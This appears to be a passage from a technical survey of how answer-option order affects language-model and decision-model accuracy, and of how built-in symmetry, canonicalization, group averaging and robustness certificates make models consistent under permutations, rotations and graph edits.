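The simplest random test shuffles the answer options once. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes such a test on questions from the US law school admission exam. The shuffle changed the answers of frontier models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.5% to 6.2% of items, and those of small models on 25% to 30%. Even the small models' accuracy did not change significantly, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Average accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that the order mattered.

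Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, checks for this on one small dataset. Reordering the options changed the score of Grok 4, one of the leading models it covers, more than rerunning the questions in the same order did. Reordering generally affected smaller models more than larger ones.

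Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried every rotation of the option list, so a question with four options appeared in four orders. They counted the questions on which the model's choice changed with the order. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU choices that changed | ARC accuracy | ARC choices that changed |
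|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |

The more accurate models mostly changed their choices less, and every model changed less on the easier questions, probably because order matters most when a model is uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's earlier conjecture that the sensitivity arises when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. It also cites a study by Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect a bias towards particular positions only where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors for a bias to show. A new model may therefore look insensitive to order on an old benchmark only because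 the questions are too easy for it.

Accuracy and consistency don't always improve together. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its MMLU accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but the share of questions on which its choice changed fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency by about seven points. Another method had GPT-4.1 mini answer in its own words before seeing the options, then matched that answer to one of them. This reduced the share of changed choices by 7.6 points without improving accuracy.

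Vision-language models show a similar pattern with size. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark of detailed multiple-choice questions about pictures, puts three of the options in all six orders and leaves the last one in place. Consistency across the orders rose with model size within each family, but was much lower than average accuracy for every model. The best consistency score was 35.9%, from a model with 78 billion parameters.

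### Average and worst-case accuracy

These tests tried at most six orders per question. A list of ten options has millions of orders, and an attacker who controls the order can search for one that causes an error. The same applies to tables, whose rows and columns often have no natural order. *The Power of Order* (2026) proposes a search for the table arrangement most likely to make a language model err.

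GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the DeepSeek model in the chess study have also been superseded. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) extends option-order testing to GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It tests only the original order, its reverse and six random ones, so it does not measure the models' worst case. It also runs them at low reasoning effort, so it does not measure their best performance.

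*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compares average and worst-case accuracy more directly. It tests ten decision models, all from 2026, including the OpenAI Decisions API. These models choose from a list of options in a single pass, for example to route a customer's request or to pick a tool for an AI agent. They are built for speed, so the results may not carry over to the strongest general models.

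The models answered each K-option question in K different orders, chosen so that each option appeared once in every position. Average accuracy is the mean over these orders. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in all of them, and testing every possible order would lower it further. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the ten models' worst-case accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than their average accuracy, in relative terms.

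Larger models tended to do better. Over seven datasets, d3-nano, with 2.2 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 70.2% and a worst-case accuracy of 61.7%. The larger d3-mini, with 4.5 billion, scored 78.9% and 72.7%, so the gap shrank from 8.5 points to 6.2. But Kev, with 4 billion, scored 68.9% and 50.2%. Its average was almost the same as d3-nano's, but its worst case was more than 11 points lower, so average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. Mammoth, the largest open model at 27 billion, lost only about three points less than d3-nano on MMLU-Pro.

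Liu and colleagues also found that worst-case accuracy falls sharply as the list of options grows. When sorting users' requests by intent, the OpenAI system kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this drop comes from the test, which tries each question in as many orders as it has options, so a question with 151 options has 151 chances to fail instead of four. If the system failed independently on 0.74% of orders, however many options there were, it would keep 97.8% of its average accuracy over four orders and about 33% over 151, which is less than the 44.2% it actually kept. The drop therefore doesn't show that the system is more likely to fail on any single order when the list is longer.

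For another model, Intern-Decision, a longer list of options does seem to make each order more likely to cause an error. The model kept 96.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 7.5% with 60. The same calculation predicts about 53% for 60 options, so the extra orders explain only part of the drop.

Small inconsistencies also add up when a system makes several decisions in a row. On web-browsing tasks, Mammoth's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average rate after one step and 53.8% after five.

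## What removes the vulnerability, and what can be proved

Larger models gave contradictory answers less often, but every decision model Liu and colleagues tested still lost accuracy when the researchers searched for the worst order of the options. Designers who want consistent answers can build the symmetry into the model, add a step that makes an ordinary model symmetric, or train the model on transformed examples, and their choice affects what anyone can prove about the model.

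### Building the symmetry in

If a model has the same symmetries as its task, there is no need to test the symmetries separately. Schuchardt and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that such a model's prediction f(x) meets their definition of robustness if and only if it is robust in the ordinary norm ball around x, with the same ε and δ.

The proof takes one line. Their definition compares f(x) with g⁻¹·f(g·x') for every input x' in the ball and every symmetry g. An equivariant model satisfies f(g·x') = g·f(x'), so

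g⁻¹·f(g·x') = g⁻¹·g·f(x') = f(x')

The symmetry g has dropped out, and comparing f(x) with f(x') is the ordinary test.

In the two-number example, the rule "the larger number exceeds 1.5" ignores the order of the numbers, and it gives the same answer at every point less than 1.5 from (3, 0). By Proposition 2, it also gives that answer at every point less than 1.5 from (0, 3), so those points don't need a separate test.

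The equivalence also works in the other direction, so a symmetric model that fails under ordinary noise fails the full definition. Schuchardt and colleagues attacked PointNet, a symmetric model that ignores the order of points, by changing its input with a single gradient step. They also attacked a symmetric graph network with a method derived from its own certificate. They concluded that symmetric models still need to become more robust.

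### What old certificates turn out to prove

Proposition 2 applies to any proof of ordinary robustness, so it extends existing certificates. Suppose a certificate guarantees that a graph network's node labels stay the same when an attacker adds or removes any one edge. If the network is equivariant to renumbering, the guarantee also covers an attacker who changes one edge and then renumbers all the nodes, and each node keeps its label under its new number.

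This turns a guarantee in the l0 norm, which counts changed table entries, into one for the graph edit distance. Deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard, but the certificate doesn't require it. The certificate only has to hold for the original numbering of the nodes. For a graph with 20 nodes, it then holds for the other 2 × 10^18 numberings too.

Schuchardt and colleagues also extended the existing certificates for graph networks to edits with different costs. If adding an edge costs 4 and removing one costs 1, a budget of 8 allows two additions, eight removals, or one addition and four removals. These costs would suit a setting where attackers can remove links more easily than forge them.

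Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) published the same idea for point clouds a year earlier, in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. They start with any region in which a classifier's label is provably constant. If the classifier is invariant, they can add the whole orbit of every input in the region, which gives what they call an orbit-based certificate.

Using this certificate requires checking whether a given input lies in the enlarged region. For a classifier that ignores shifts, Schuchardt and Günnemann subtract the average movement of the points and measure what is left. Moving all 1,024 points of a cloud by one unit in the same direction is an l2 change of 32, far beyond any realistic budget, but the subtraction reduces it to zero. For a classifier that ignores rotations, a standard matrix calculation finds the rotation that best aligns the perturbed cloud with the original,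 and the remaining difference must be within the budget.

They then asked whether the symmetry could be used to prove even more. An orbit-based certificate starts from a ball certified for all classifiers with the same vote shares, including asymmetric ones. Excluding the asymmetric ones gives the strongest certificate that the vote shares and the symmetry allow. This certificate can be much stronger than the simpler orbit-based one, but the two are close when the noise used for certification is weak. The 2022 paper doesn't address whether the label should be constant throughout the enlarged region. That depends on the symmetries of the task, which the later definition takes into account.

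### Smoothing that keeps the symmetry

Many symmetric networks have no specialised certificate. None existed for rotation-equivariant models when Schuchardt and colleagues wrote, so they used randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. But the smoothed model isn't necessarily symmetric, even if the original is.

Suppose the noise moves the points of a scanned chair up and down but not sideways. This blurs the height of the seat when the chair is upright, but the depth when it is lying on its back. A rotation-invariant classifier's votes could then be quite different for the two positions, and Proposition 2 would no longer apply.

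Schuchardt and colleagues prove that smoothing preserves the symmetry under two conditions:

- Transforming the input and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then transforming the result.
- The rule that combines the outputs is itself equivariant.

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction meets the first condition for rotations, reflections and shifts because it has no preferred direction. It also meets the condition for reordering because every point receives the same kind of noise. For graphs, the noise adds each missing edge with one fixed probability and deletes each existing edge with another, so the numbering of the nodes makes no difference.

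A majority vote meets the second condition in any invariant classification task. The condition is harder to meet when predicting forces. Taking the median of each coordinate fails because the result depends on the axes. For example, the predictions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0). Rotating all three by 45 degrees moves the median to (0, 0.71), but it should have stayed at (0, 0), which rotation does not move. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use center smoothing, which finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the predictions and returns its centre. This centre rotates with the predictions because a ball has the same shape in every direction.

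### Certified point clouds, molecules and graphs

For point clouds, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed PointNet and DGCNN, another network that ignores the order of the points, and tested them on ModelNet40. Each object had 1,024 points scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, both networks kept an accuracy above 80%, and DGCNN had clearly stronger guarantees. More noise extends the guarantees but costs accuracy:

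| Noise | PointNet accuracy | DGCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 90.4% |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% |

The largest distance certified was about 0.8, enough to move every point by 0.025. This limit comes mainly from sampling, because only 10,000 noisy copies of each object were classified and the result had to hold with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the vote share can only be guaranteed to be at least about 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 3.2 times the noise level. 3DVerifier, a specialised certificate for PointNet, reaches 0.959 on average without sampling. Proposition 2 extends that guarantee to reordered points, but 3DVerifier doesn't work for DGCNN.

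These networks were not invariant to rotation, so the guarantees cover only noise and reordering. They don't rule out the rotation attacks that Zhao and colleagues used to fool PointNet.

The experiment on molecular forces covers rotation. It tests DimeNet++, a network that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and renumbering of the atoms, on MD17, a collection of many configurations of eight molecules. The network's average test error was between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å, depending on the molecule. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified limit on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than this error. The guarantee also holds for any rotation of the perturbed molecule, provided the predicted forces are rotated back before the comparison.

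These perturbations are extremely small, and Schuchardt and colleagues were concerned more with measurement errors and rounding in earlier simulation steps than with attackers. Stronger noise increased the certified distance roughly in proportion, but it also loosened the limit on how much the forces could change.

Symmetry extends whatever robustness a network already has but does not create it, so networks with the same symmetries can have very different guarantees. SphereNet has the same symmetries as SchNet and predicted forces more accurately, but its certified limits were more than ten times worse, at 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

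The graph experiments used Cora-ML, a network of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, where the task is to label each paper with one of seven subjects. The noise deleted each link with 80% probability and added each missing link with 0.1% probability. Giving added links more weight in the edit budget greatly increased the share of papers with correct, certified labels at a given budget, while giving deleted links more weight had almost no effect. Added links therefore seem to be more dangerous than deleted ones.

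The amount of robustness that can be proved still depends on the certificate that Proposition 2 extends. When the attacker could change the papers' attributes instead of the links, a loose method certified edit distances of at most 10, while a tighter one certified distances of more than 50 on the same data.

### Averaging over the group

A designer who already has a good model without the right symmetry can make it symmetric from the outside. One way is to run it on every transformed version of the input and average the outputs:

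F(x) = average over g of f(g⁻¹·x)

Transforming x only changes the order in which the versions are averaged, so F is exactly invariant. For an equivariant task, one also transforms each output back before averaging, which gives the average of g·f(g⁻¹·x).

The averaged model is consistent but can still be wrong. For example, if the model that looks only at the first number uses that number as its score, the averaged score at both (3, 0) and (0, 3) is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. This doesn't exceed the threshold of 1.5, so the averaged model labels both inputs 0, although the correct label is 1. The original model labeled only (3, 0) correctly.

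The amount of computation is a bigger problem. A square image has four quarter turns, so averaging over them takes four runs of the model instead of one. Averaging over every ordering of a ten-point cloud takes 3,628,800 runs, and there are infinitely many rotations by arbitrary angles. Averaging over a random sample takes fewer runs, but the symmetry is then only approximate. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) adds that the average may include transformed inputs that the model has never learned to handle, and therefore favours finding one suitable version of the input.

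### Moving inputs to a standard form

Canonicalization moves every input to a standard form before the model sees it. If h(x) is the transformation that takes the standard form to x, then

F(x) = f(h(x)⁻¹·x)

for an invariant task, and h(x)·f(h(x)⁻¹·x) for an equivariant one. All symmetric copies of an input have the same standard form, so the model has to run only once. In the two-number example, the standard form can list the larger number first. The model that looks only at the first number then always looks at the larger one, and becomes the correct rule.

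The same trick works for multiple-choice questions. Sorting the options alphabetically before they reach a language model removes any effect of their original order, as long as the model answers identical prompts identically. The model may still be wrong, but an attacker can no longer make it wrong by shuffling the options.

For point clouds, converting each input to a standard form can leave the model vulnerable to small perturbations inside a norm ball. Suppose the standard form rotates a flat shape about its centre until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point is at (0.01, 0), the shape is already in standard form. Noise that moves the point to (0, 0.01), a distance of about 0.014, makes the procedure rotate the whole shape by a quarter turn. The model then receives a very different list of coordinates, and its answer may change.

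A cleverer choice of standard form can't avoid this. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that every standard form for rotations is discontinuous somewhere if the point cloud has at least as many points as dimensions. The same is true for reordering points in two or more dimensions. In one dimension the points are just numbers, and sorting them gives a continuous standard form.

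Averaging over a few well-chosen versions of the input with equal weights doesn't help either. For reordering, Dym and colleagues showed that only the average over all n! orders is guaranteed to keep the output continuous. They instead give the versions different weights that change smoothly with the input, so that a version's weight falls to zero before it drops out of the average. For 1,000 distinct points in three-dimensional space, this takes at most 2,997 orders. For rotations of the same points, their construction may need up to 999,000 versions.

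A model with a discontinuous standard form is still exactly symmetric, so Proposition 2 applies to it. But a norm-ball certificate for the inner model isn't enough, because small noise in the input can greatly change what that model receives. The certificate has to cover the whole system, including the step that finds the standard form. Randomized smoothing can provide such a certificate because it doesn't assume the system is continuous.

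Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, avoid the jumps by letting the classifier choose the orientation. They compare this to someone who turns a picture around to see whether it looks like a horse from any side. For each class, the system searches for the rotation that gives that class its highest score, then picks the class with the highest of these scores.

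This is continuous because a little noise that changes a class's score by less than 0.01 at every rotation also changes the highest score by less than 0.01, even if a different rotation now gives the highest score. In practice the program tries a limited number of rotations and refines the best one, so both the symmetry and the continuity are approximate.

Lin and Levie compared the main remedies on ModelNet40, with every training and test object rotated at random:

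| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations during training | 74.7% | 88.6% |
| The same, with a larger stored set of rotated objects | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Rotation symmetry built in | 77.2% | 90.2% |
| Learned standard form | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Orientation chosen by the classifier | 81.1% | 91.6% |

The differences between the remedies are smaller than the difference between the two networks. The results are also for random rotations, so they don't show how each method would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst rotation.

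### Standard forms for photographs and robots

For photographs, the standard form can be the view that looks most typical. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces several versions of an image and scores how typical each one looks. The scoring uses CLIP, which matches images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The most typical version then goes to a separate classifier. The method works with existing classifiers and needs no training.

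They tested it on images rotated by multiples of 45 degrees. A small CIFAR-10 network reached 72% accuracy on rotated images after training on rotations, 72.1% with the new step instead, and 73.2% with both. On ImageNet, the step scored up to 11 points higher than standard forms that other researchers had trained for smaller datasets.

The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation because the system has to score every candidate. Singhal and colleagues suggest saving some of this computation by first checking whether the image is already upright, which they could do with 95% accuracy. They also warn that the system can give the same wrong answer for every version of an image if the classifier handles the standard view badly. *CP²*, another paper from 2025, deals with this by training the standardising network to prefer poses that are common in the data.

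Shifman and Weiss's method for shifted photographs also puts the image in a standard form, by always picking the highest-scoring square. They adapted it to wrap-around shifts, where no pixels are lost, and there it gave full consistency without retraining.

Robotics researchers have recently adopted the approach because they often start from very large pretrained models. *SAVLA* (2026) calls it impractical to build equivariance into every layer of a model with billions of parameters. *SAVLA* instead rotates the camera image to a standard orientation for the pretrained part, and uses an equivariant network for the much smaller part that controls the robot's movements. The weak point is the orientation estimate, because any error in it directly affects the robot's action.

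*Eq.Bot* (2026) reports that adding a standard form gave the best scores on five of six measures in a robot-manipulation benchmark. The model with the standard form scored 82.6 on familiar tasks, compared with 79.8 for the best competing model. These scores measure how well the robots did their tasks, not how often their actions changed when someone rotated the scene.

### Learning the symmetry, with limited certificates

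Training on transformed examples works with almost any model. Random rotations, worst-of-ten training and voting all made image classifiers much more robust to rotation, but none of them guarantees robustness at every angle. Researchers have therefore developed certificates that prove robustness over a limited range of angles.

The first precise method was DeepG, which Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. It has to deal with infinitely many angles, and with pixel values that change in a complicated way between them. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works:

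1. The program rotates the image by a sample of angles and records the brightness of each pixel. For every pixel, it fits one straight line just below the recorded values and another just above.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's brightness and each line can change with the angle.
3. It uses this limit to move the lines apart until they are certain to hold at every angle, including those between the samples.

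Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.2 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 1 degree and 0.6 at 2 degrees. The lower line runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so at 1 degree the brightness is 0.1 above the line. If this gap can change by at most 0.3 per degree, it can't fall below 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 anywhere in the range, so lowering the line by 0.2 ensures that it never exceeds the pixel's brightness. Splitting the range into shorter pieces makes the correction smaller.

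A standard verifier then checks every image whose pixels stay between their lines. If the check succeeds, no rotation in the range changes the label, but a failed check is inconclusive because many of the images between the lines aren't rotations of the original.

DeepG is precise but slow. The 2026 version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's repeated searches with direct formulas that run on graphics processors. It is up to 526 times faster at the same precision. Its developers, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

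*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports pixel bounds about 40% tighter than DeepG's on MNIST, in 0.2 seconds per image instead of 2, though its method ran on a graphics processor and DeepG did not. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues made verification fast enough to use while training a network to be certifiable. They also verified a network for autonomous driving.

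*TSS* (2020) adapts randomized smoothing to particular transformations. For some, such as blur, it takes a vote over copies of the image transformed by random amounts. This does not work for rotation because of interpolation, so TSS rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and takes a vote at each angle over copies with added pixel noise. Each vote certifies a small norm ball around the rotated image. If the balls cover the images at all the angles in between, no rotation in the range changes the label. TSS gave the first certificates against such transformations on full-size ImageNet, and they hold with 99.9% confidence.

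These methods become slow when an attacker can combine transformations. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) analyzed an ImageNet network under rotations of up to 20 degrees combined with scaling and shifts. In tests of one kind of transformation at a time, the network's verified accuracy matched its accuracy under grid search, which suggests that the grids had missed few harmful angles.

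Certificates for a range of rotations usually leave out pixel noise, so they don't meet the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues, in which an attacker can use both rotation and noise. They are useful where large rotations can't occur or would be obvious, as with a camera fixed to an aircraft. A certificate for rotations up to 10 degrees is of little use for molecules, which can have any orientation.

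### Should designers build symmetry in at all?

Proposition 2 assumes exact symmetry, but most rotations of a photograph require interpolation, which breaks the symmetry. The two steps in the proof, moving g through the model and cancelling it with its inverse, then hold only approximately. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for almost symmetric models to future work.

Designers also may not know the symmetries of the task. If they build in a wrong one, more data can't correct it. A model that learns from examples can learn which classes look the same upside down. Singhal and colleagues add that many changes in the real world, such as seeing an object from a new side, don't form a group of image transformations.

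The most practical objection to building in symmetry is that some leading models do without it. Schuchardt and colleagues concede that vision transformers, which lack built-in symmetry, perform better on some tasks. In chemistry, where the symmetries are certain, AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures without built-in rotation symmetry, and several networks predict atomic forces without it. Equivariant layers often need heavy computation that runs poorly on standard hardware. Many researchers conclude from such cases that large models learn whatever structure they need and that hand-built structure eventually hinders them.

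Recent experiments only partly support this. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. Equivariant transformers learned from fewer examples, but ordinary ones caught up when they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. When both kinds used the same amount of computation, the equivariant ones did better at every amount tested.

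Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can even grow. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and forces. In each case, the error fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

error = F · C^(−γ)

where F and γ depend on the network. If symmetry only lowered F, it would reduce the error by the same factor at every scale, and a larger ordinary model could make up for it. But γ was also higher for networks with more elaborate built-in symmetry. To see what this means, take exponents of 0.1 and 0.2. With a hundred times more computation, the first network's error shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and the second's by 2.5, so the gap between them widens. The equivariant networks kept their advantage when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted hours of training instead of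 arithmetic operations, which allows for their slower calculations.

They also tried two simpler substitutes. Penalizing asymmetric predictions during training did not give the same benefit. Averaging the ordinary network's predictions over several rotations lowered F but left γ unchanged, and adding more rotations after the first few hardly helped.

This is strong evidence for force prediction at the sizes Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested, but each network had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the question is still open for the largest models. They also left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable in training, and the special pretraining used for Orb, one of the successful networks without built-in symmetry.

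A model can be as accurate as an equivariant one and still not be exactly symmetric, so accuracy isn't the only consideration. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested this with very small networks. Training on rotations from the whole group closed the gap in task performance, but the predictions never became exactly equivariant.

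How much the remaining asymmetry matters depends on the output. If, for every input in the ball and every symmetry, transforming the input and then undoing the transformation on the output changes the prediction by at most η, and noise alone changes it by at most δ, then noise and symmetry together change it by at most δ + η. For molecular forces, a small η may be harmless. For a classifier, an error in the scores is harmless only if the winning class leads by enough to keep the label the same. In both cases η must bound the worst case, whereas testing a trained model on random rotations only gives an average.
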